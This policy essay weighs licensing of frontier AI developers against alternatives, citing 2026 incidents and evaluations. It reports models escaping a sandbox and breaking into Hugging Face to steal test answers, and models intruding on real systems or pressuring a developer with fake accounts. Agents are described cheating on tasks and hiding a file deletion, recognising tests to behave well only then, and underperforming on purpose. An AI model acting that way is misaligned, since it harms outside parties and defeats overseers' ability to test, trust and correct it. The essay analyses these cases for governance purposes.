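An app developer might give up over a few thousand euros of legal work, but a company that has spent $140 million on training will not. The findings on vendors are more relevant to AI. Websites chose Google without any official telling them to. They were partly responsible for what their vendors did with personal data, and a large, familiar company probably looked safer. A bank that has to answer for its AI supplier may reason in the same way. Small vendors had no official approval to show under the GDPR, but a licence could help a small AI supplier by giving the bank assurance that the supplier's reputation could not.

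AI rules are too recent for comparable studies. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025. China's clearance system has been in force longer, and it didn't stop Moonshot or DeepSeek, both of which grew under it. But China mainly tests what chatbots say, which is much cheaper to control than what a model could help an attacker do.

### When rivals agree to slow down

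Leading laboratories could also restrict competition without a licensing scheme, by agreeing among themselves to slow down. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down for the sake of safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country.

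The subscribers suing the companies say they made an illegal agreement that reduces the value of their subscriptions (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or for an exemption from competition law. They object that the firms chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (quoted in Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

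American law gives them some support. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. If the AI companies did agree to hold back their products, they may not be able to defend the agreement by arguing that AI is dangerous.

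The subscribers must first prove there was an agreement, and four executives praising the same idea in public may not amount to one. A slowdown is also hard to see in the products. On Raschka's scale, the best closed model scored about 337 at the start of September and 368 by early December, although laboratories may have started the later models before the essay appeared.

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. How much a waiver would harm competition depends on what the companies discuss. If they share a method for detecting jailbreaks, each can still release its models whenever it likes, and users get safer products. But if they agree on release dates or a maximum level of capability, they limit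 what customers can buy, whatever their reasons.

The limits that OpenAI proposed in November come close to that line. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes them as "common limits" that each laboratory could adopt individually, and responds by publishing figures on Anthropic's own models of a kind that laboratories rarely share. If each company really decides for itself, there may be no agreement to prosecute. But a company that will slow down only if its rivals do has a strong reason to want an agreement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow development alone.

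Competition law gives laboratories that want a common limit a reason to seek licensing rather than a private agreement, which is legally riskier. Since a 1961 case about railways that campaigned against truckers, the Supreme Court has held that competition law doesn't punish companies for asking the government for a law, even one meant to hurt their rivals.

The leading laboratories may also need a law for a practical reason. If they agreed to hold back for three months and Moonshot carried on, Moonshot would roughly catch up. They would then have to abandon the agreement, bring Moonshot into it, or find a government able to stop Moonshot from selling to their customers.

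## Would a licence make frontier AI safer?

Licensing that kept some startups out of frontier AI could still be worth having if it prevented enough harm. That depends on whether a model can badly hurt people who never dealt with its developer, whether the developer could pay for the damage, whether some developers are much more dangerous than others, and whether officials can tell which. There is far more evidence on these questions now than when Altman first asked for a licence. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) point out that several once-hypothetical risks are now documented.

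### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them without the filters that normally block such attacks, inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The sandbox's only link to the outside was a server for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to move through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access.

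The models then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and further unknown flaws to break into its servers and took the answers from its database. OpenAI (2026) found no sign that the models were seeking anything else.

Anthropic had similar failures. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test was misconfigured and the systems they attacked were real. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI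 cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

Some incidents involved much more ordinary work. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Fortune reported that one model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders.

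Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, so the break-in is a clear example of an externality. It is weaker evidence that a model could cause a catastrophe, because OpenAI had asked the models to hack and security staff at both companies noticed the intrusion. Anthropic says the cases in its October report had minimal impact. But the July break-in shows that a capable model can escape from an environment its developer thought secure and attack an outsider nobody had told it to target.

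### Could the developers pay?

OpenAI could surely afford to compensate Hugging Face, and the $146.6 billion that Anthropic had available in September would cover most accidents, but not an epidemic that did $1 trillion of damage. A startup with $750 million couldn't pay for even a $1 billion accident. Shavell's argument about limited assets therefore supports safety rules to prevent catastrophes at every developer, and much smaller accidents at new developers.

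Victims may also not know whom to sue. Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and several days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. The Philadelphia police complained that it had taken two months for anyone to detect and report the false tip. If a criminal had used a downloaded model instead, perhaps no company would have come forward.

### How much do the models differ?

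A licence can screen out danger only if some applicants are more dangerous than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. The test covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

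| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences are large, and some are between models from the same company. Google's three models in the table range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation, which may explain part of the gap, but the two Gemini 4 models also differ by a factor of more than two. Customers would therefore learn little about any one model from a licence held by Google as a firm, whereas a regulator that approved each release separately could allow one model and block another.

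Gray Swan also tests safeguards against people who want help with biological weapons. Its attacks got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in 2.9 per cent of attempts and Gemini 4 Neon's in 6.2 per cent. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried 25 times would have a 52 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and an 80 per cent chance against Neon. A developer can watch for repeated attempts and close the account, so officials would need to examine its monitoring as well as its model.

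### From cheating to catastrophe

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that minor cheating is a sign of more serious problems. Some evidence supports this view. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) mentions an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. The July break-in was an attempt to cheat on a test.

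Even so, nobody can turn Gray Swan's percentages into a probability of catastrophe. A model that cheats in 60 per cent of runs but can't hack is less dangerous than one that cheats in 1 per cent of runs and can hack. The worst behaviour may also be too rare to appear in a test. A model that did something catastrophic once in every million tasks would have about a 1 per cent chance of doing so in 10,000 test runs, but its users might give it a million tasks in a day.

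### Why a dangerous model can pass

To approve a model, officials would need to know what it can do and how it will behave when nobody is checking, and tests can miss both.

Tests that are too easy miss some of a model's abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved, and METR concluded that it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without writing harder tasks (METR, 2026). For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). Testers can also underestimate a model because they don't find the best instructions or tools for it, or because the model deliberately does badly.

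Behaviour is harder to test, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether newer models did better because Anthropic's training had improved or because the models detected that they were being tested.

Asking the models about their behaviour doesn't help much. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in a set of UK AISI tests took forbidden shortcuts, and that their answers described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked about it afterwards. AISI found the cheating with an automated monitor that may miss some cases, so it treats its figures as minimums.

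Passing a safety test can be almost uninformative if models can recognise the test. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and 95 per cent of safe models pass. If only 20 per cent of dangerous models pass, about one in 91 of the models that pass is dangerous. If dangerous models recognise the test and 90 per cent of them pass, the figure is about one in 21, barely lower than the one in 20 before testing.

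METR raised this kind of doubt about Anthropic's own safety case in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

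An official with the same evidence would have had good reason to approve the July models. But that reason will disappear as models become more capable, and the official might then receive an equally reassuring report about a dangerous model.

Some evidence also arrives too late for a release decision. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. METR was reassured partly because nobody had reported the model automating any important field since its release, which is evidence that officials deciding beforehand could not have had.

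### Models the public never uses

A release approval applies only to models that a developer wants to release. One of the models in the July break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell. Another was GPT-5.6 Sol, but approval to sell it with its filters on would not have controlled how OpenAI tested it with them off. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident a day earlier, in which an unreleased model escaped from a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an internal "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

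Outsiders know little about such models unless the developer tells them. After the break-in, executives at other AI companies demanded more details, and OpenAI promised a report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, but officials could use that power only after learning of the danger.

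A licence for the company, or for developing a model, could cover internal use. But a developer would need the licence before it had a finished model to test, so officials would have to judge the company's precautions instead.

### Assessors inside the company

Some developers now let outsiders examine those precautions. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot project by METR, assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff roughly the same access as an employee. Amodei had compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Embedded assessors can study how a company trains, monitors and uses its models, as well as the finished product. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

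More access can change what assessors find. The October review relied on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have stopped its publication. METR had much more confidential data in November, when its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, this time the risk from AI that automates research. But METR thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds.

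Preparing records for outsiders can also expose a company's own mistakes. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its tests and found three intrusions. In August, while gathering records for METR, staff came across some that the search had missed, which contained a fourth intrusion. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

The public still has to take a lot on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explaining that it could help other developers. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, shares a research centre with employees of AI laboratories, and has only powers that Anthropic can take away. A law that made access compulsory would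 deal with the last problem, though METR's staff would still have friends at the companies they assess.

### What a licence would not reach

An American licence could stop a Chinese company from selling a model in the United States, but not from building it or selling it elsewhere. It would also have little effect on models that people have already downloaded. According to InternetUA, open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot showed some of the worst cheating in Gray Swan's test.

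Someone who stole a closed model's weights could run the model without a licence. Officials could make good security a condition of the developer's licence, and security is easier to inspect than a model's goals. But a single theft would put the model beyond their control, because the thief could make any number of copies.

Developers can also change a model after approval. They can train it further, give it more computing time for each task, or connect it to new tools that turn an approved chatbot into an agent that can operate a computer. Safeguards can fail as well. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that one of Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. Officials who checked the filter only on the day of approval could easily have missed it too.

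### Would a few months help?

A supporter of licensing can admit all these gaps and still want to control the few companies that build the most capable models. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, so a dangerous ability would soon reach everyone anyway, but control would give defenders a head start each time a new ability appeared. A few months is long enough to fix a lot of software, as Anthropic's partners showed with Mythos. It is probably too short to prepare for a new biological weapon, because defenders might need a vaccine and factories to make it.

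The head start is useful only if defenders have the new model while attackers don't. A licence that kept the model from both would waste most of the time gained.

### What opponents fear

Hugging Face's experience shows how hard it is to choose defenders in advance. The company used open-weight models to investigate the break-in, and OpenAI added it to its programme of trusted users only afterwards. A list of approved defenders drawn up in June could easily have left it out. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

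Licensing would also concentrate power. Fewer companies might have the strongest models, and all of them would depend on officials who could refuse permission for reasons unrelated to safety. Secrecy, as with the White House's unpublished framework, would make such abuse harder to detect.

A licensing law could fix the wrong test in place. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait leave people exposed. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with broad principles and close supervision, then adding detailed rules as regulators learn more. They think regulators are better at judging whether a company's precautions are adequate than at writing them.

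A licence may also make people less careful. A hospital that would normally keep a new AI agent away from patient records might let it in if the government had approved it. If METR is right about the current methods, an official who certified that a model had no dangerous motives would be claiming something that nobody knows to be true.

### Which dangers could a licence reduce now?

Licensing could help most with carelessness inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents partly to the models, which were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task, and partly to poor operational security. Inspectors can check security before a dangerous test begins, including whether the test environment has a route to the internet, who is watching the models, and how quickly someone could shut them down. They would probably not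 have found the unknown flaw in OpenAI's package server, but they could have required a second barrier behind it. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) likewise argues that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy their models.

Requiring permission in advance has an advantage over enforcing a standard for frontier AI, because a test can cause harm the first time it is run. Licensing inspections would also make a model's weights harder to steal.

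A licence could also reduce the misuse of closed models. Outsiders can already measure how often safeguards fail, and officials could refuse to approve a model whose safeguards fail too often. A licence would do less to prevent misuse of a particular ability once an open-weight model had that ability too.

Officials can't yet reliably test whether a model capable of causing a catastrophe has hidden motives. For that danger, release approval would be like the poor test in the weedkiller example, which was never the best option.

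## Which terms of a licence decide whom it protects?

The need to inspect a laboratory before a dangerous test is a sensible reason to license it. But a law passed for that reason could still cap the number of laboratories, exempt existing ones or let their executives judge applications. Licensing rules in other trades have included all of these terms.

### How many licences, and who decides?

London's limit of twenty printing houses gave trained printers a reason to run secret ones. A cap makes sense for radio stations, whose signals interfere with one another, but not for AI laboratories. An AI licence should therefore go to every developer that meets the standard.

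A cap can also arise without anyone voting for it. Suppose an agency can examine 12 models a year and developers submit 20. After three years, 24 models are waiting, and a new applicant would wait two years. Congress could avoid this by charging fees that pay for more examiners, as it has for drug approvals since 1992. If the fees rose with revenue, the largest laboratories would pay for most of the examiners.

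North Carolina's dentists used their licensing board to drive out cheaper teeth-whiteners, and a licensing panel of executives from leading AI laboratories would be tempted to do the same to their own competitors. An agency will need the knowledge of the laboratories' engineers, but it can hear their evidence without giving them votes.

Political favouritism remains a risk even with the industry off the panel. Critics suspected it when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary appoints the under secretary who writes the rules and licenses outside evaluators. The Secretary also decides whether to halt a model. The main protection against favouritism would be the duty to give reasons and defend them in court.

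### Firms that are already there

Grandfathering let existing truckers keep their routes in the 1930s and exempted West Virginia's long-established doctors from a test of medical knowledge. An exemption for AI models already on sale would matter less, because newer models soon replace most of them. An exemption for AI companies would last much longer. The early aviation rules are a better precedent because they let pilots keep flying while officials considered their applications, but only for a few months.

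The FRONTIER Act gives incumbents a small advantage of this kind. A developer that is already large when the Act passes has a year to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor, while one that becomes large two years later has 90 days.

Incumbents can also benefit from how the rules define a new model. Boeing kept modifying a 1967 aircraft partly because a new design would have needed fuller certification. The FRONTIER Act requires a fresh public report after a "substantial modification", such as publishing a model's weights or adding a feature that calls for a new risk assessment. Regulations would settle which changes count as substantial.

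Renewal can favour incumbents too. Early radio licences were short, but the commission preferred stations with longer records. Professional boards are often lenient with colleagues. An AI developer renewing its licence should have to pass the same test as a newcomer that year. Approval of a model should also lapse early if someone finds a serious new way around its safeguards.

### Reasons, deadlines and winners

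The "public interest" test in radio was so vague that officials could choose a winner first and find reasons afterwards. The problem with the 2026 executive order is that its test for deciding which models are covered is classified. Some secrecy is reasonable, since developers can train a model to answer published questions. An agency could keep the questions secret but publish the abilities it tests for, the pass mark and the procedure for disputing a result.

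The standard itself can favour the market leader. The FRONTIER Act weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, and a developer can claim much larger benefits for a model with 500 million users than for an equally risky one with 5 million.

When officials miss a deadline, a licensing law must either allow the product's release or keep it waiting. Until 1962, American drug law allowed release. Automatic release would be tolerable for a model on its developer's own servers, because officials could still order the developer to switch it off. It would be far riskier for published weights, which nobody can recall. But if a missed deadline counted as refusal for open-weight models, a slow office could ruin their developers. They would need a quick way to ask a court to force a decision, because a startup with six months' money can't wait a year for an appeal.

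The Civil Aeronautics Board asked whether the public needed another long-distance airline and never found that it did. An AI agency shouldn't be able to set prices or ask whether the country needs another laboratory. It might still favour some customers over others, as officials did in June when they helped decide who got early access. If access must be limited for a time, the law could list the kinds of organisation that qualify, such as hospitals and makers of widely used software, and let any such organisation apply.

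### Which developers should need a licence?

A high threshold misses dangerous models, but lowering it burdens startups whose models are harmless. Lawmakers have mostly based the threshold on training compute, because a developer can estimate it in advance from the number of chips and the length of the run. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act and California's later law, SB 53, use the same number.

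Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had shown models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to be especially dangerous. Supporters of SB 1047 wanted to cover the generation after GPT-4 and chose training compute as a rough proxy. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which worked through a problem before answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming, although its training almost certainly fell below that threshold. Such models also do better with more computing time per question, which a count of training compute leaves out.

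The threshold of 10²⁶ operations now misses most of a leading laboratory's products. Some of the Claude models that Anthropic trained with fewer operations in 2026 advanced the frontier, as Kaplan disclosed that December. According to backslashN, Anthropic's count includes the later stages of training, so a broader definition of training wouldn't solve the problem.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could spend $20 billion on models just below the threshold and have no obligations under it. Even a company that has crossed the threshold must publish safety plans and reports only for its models above it, and the Commerce Secretary could halt only those models. If one of Anthropic's cheaper models turned out to be its best at hacking, the Act might not cover it.

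The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. Under the bill, any change should take account of better algorithms, but these are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If the computing required halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years.

A minimum training cost has a similar weakness. SB 1047's sponsors added a $100 million minimum so that the bill wouldn't cover ever smaller companies as computing became cheaper. At $140 million for 10²⁶ operations, $100 million buys about 0.7 × 10²⁶. If computing prices fell by 30 per cent a year, the same sum would buy more than 4 × 10²⁶ after five years. The minimum would still protect newcomers, but it would also exempt increasingly capable models.

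Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead, perhaps those that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. Financial regulators often supervise firms this way because risky products change quickly. A rule for companies can cover their security, their unreleased models and the cheap models that a compute threshold misses. It also avoids some awkward questions about what counts as training, such as whether to include the computing used to create artificial data or repeat a failed run.

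The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers follow part of this advice, but they also require high revenue, so they would not cover a laboratory that spent $10 billion on models for its own use.

A capability test measures the danger more directly. But a model may be dangerous during training, before anyone has tested it, and a test can miss what the model can do. Every developer would also have to run the test to find out whether they needed a licence.

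The table applies each threshold to imaginary models.

| Model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Company spends over $1 billion a year | Test of hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory, 3 × 10²⁶ operations, hacks well | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Large laboratory, 5 × 10²⁵ operations, hacks well | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Startup spending $300 million, 5 × 10²⁵ operations, hacks well | Missed | Missed | Covered, if the test works |
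| Startup spending $500 million, 2 × 10²⁶ operations, can't hack | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8, and a lower number is better. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks this is much better than compute alone, because developers now gain so much by using compute more efficiently. Kaplan objects that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. He also thinks developers could easily game a limit based on perplexity, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

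Licensing would probably work best if company spending determined which laboratories officials inspect and a capability test determined which models need approval. Officials could offer smaller developers a short, free version of the test, to catch dangerous models from startups without imposing another large bill on those whose models are harmless.

### What would American courts allow?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it hard for the government to require permission for speech. Courts call such a requirement a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional, even if the government could punish the same words after publication.

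The leading case on procedure is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film at a Baltimore cinema without submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the film would have received a licence, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the state's procedure made it too hard to challenge a refusal. It required three safeguards:

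- the censor must go to court and prove that the law doesn't protect the film;
- the censor may hold up the film before a court rules only for a short, fixed time;
- the court must decide promptly.

These safeguards would also help small AI companies, since the government would have to sue and prove its case. But they apply in full only when officials judge what someone wants to say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court didn't require them for permits to hold large events in a park, because the permit rules didn't depend on the content of speech. The city still had to set clear standards and let applicants challenge its decisions in court.

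An AI licence that depended on locks, staff and network security would resemble the park permit. A licence that officials could refuse because of a chatbot's political answers would be much closer to film censorship. Refusing a licence because the model explains how to make a weapon falls between the two.

The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether releasing a model is speech. The nearest precedents concern encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who objected to needing an export licence to publish his encryption code. The panel held that source code can be speech because programmers read it to exchange ideas, and that the licensing scheme lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. The appeals court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they did.

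Bernstein's argument fits model weights less well, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation. A developer could reply that it chose what the model learned and that the model produces words for users. In a 2001 case about software for copying DVDs, another appeals court accepted that code was speech but allowed restrictions aimed at what the code did. A court that took this view of AI might let the government restrict a model's ability to break into computers.

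Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional emergency order could last 45 days, and the developer would have to request a hearing. If releasing a model were speech of the kind at issue in *Freedman*, a court might find 45 days too long and might require the government to go to court itself.

### What could a government do without a licence?

California, New York and Illinois have chosen disclosure, with laws based on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Singer and colleagues, who see California's SB 53 partly as a way to gather evidence for later rules, explain that it leaves companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims.

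Disclosure can change what a company does. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, amid revelations that its models had reached government websites without authorisation. But nobody could have forced it to pause. Disclosure is also worse than a licence at preventing deliberate misuse, because an honest report that a model is good at designing weapons doesn't keep people who want weapons from using it.

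Compulsory audits can test whether a company follows its plan. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. An auditor who interviewed those employees might have taken the warnings more seriously. But a yearly audit could come months after a badly run test, whereas a licence could require an inspection beforehand. An audit also achieves little if the company wrote an easy plan for itself, so officials need to set minimum requirements.

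Lawsuits also leave the market open to new companies, and a House Democrat has proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Congress could combine this with compulsory insurance, with premiums that would depend on a developer's risk rather than its size. If every developer needed $1 billion of cover, a careful company with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a billion-dollar accident would pay about $1 million a year, plus the insurer's costs and profit. A careless one with a 1 in 100 chance would pay about $10 million.

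That works only if insurers can tell the two companies apart, and they have few past claims to judge by. Insurance is also a poor substitute for a licence when the harm is catastrophic, because a policy pays only up to its limit, or when nobody can trace an attack to a particular model.

Private certifiers could compete to assess developers. Lau and colleagues report that California passed laws in September 2026 to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Certificates could help a hospital or a bank choose a careful supplier, but they wouldn't stop criminals. Developers might also look for the most lenient certifier.

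The FRONTIER Act addresses that last problem. The under secretary must revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. Evaluators would therefore have a strong reason to report the faults they find.

Emergency powers to halt a model place a burden on a newcomer only when something goes wrong. They suit dangers discovered after release, such as a new jailbreak for a model that runs on its developer's servers. They are much worse than a licence at preventing harm from published weights or from the first run of a dangerous test. Officials must also learn of the danger in time, so these powers depend on incident reports and on employees who feel safe to speak up. The official summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no protection for such employees.

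### How the bills compare

Early reports on the MONITOR Act, introduced in December 2026, mention approval before release but give few details. The SAFE AI Act is still an outline.

| Choice | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act outline | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before release | Yes, reportedly | No | No |
| Cap on developers | None reported | None reported | None |
| Developers covered | Not reported | Awaits full text | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies |
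| Who can stop a model | Not reported | Awaits full text | The Commerce Secretary |
| Treatment of existing firms | Not reported | Awaits full text | A year to comply, against 90 days for firms that become large later |
| Ground for stopping a model | Not reported | Serious and immediate danger | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Time limits and appeals | Not reported | Awaits full text | Orders expire after 45 or 90 days, with a hearing and court review |
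| Renewal | Not reported | Awaits full text | A final order needs a new finding |
| Control of prices or number of firms | None reported | None reported | None |
| Stronger state laws | Not reported | Allowed | No new duties of the kinds the Act covers |

The FRONTIER Act leaves much to regulations that the under secretary would have to write within 180 days. These regulations would set the minimum contents of a safety plan, the conditions for licensing evaluators and the changes that count as a substantial modification. A startup may not know about the consultation on these rules, while leading developers will presumably have lawyers working on all of them.

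The maximum fines are settled. Breaking the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules could cost a company up to $1 million a day for each violation. That is about 0.5 per cent of a day's spending for a laboratory that spends $70 billion a year, but about 73 per cent for a newcomer that spends $500 million. A maximum based on each company's spending would treat them more equally.
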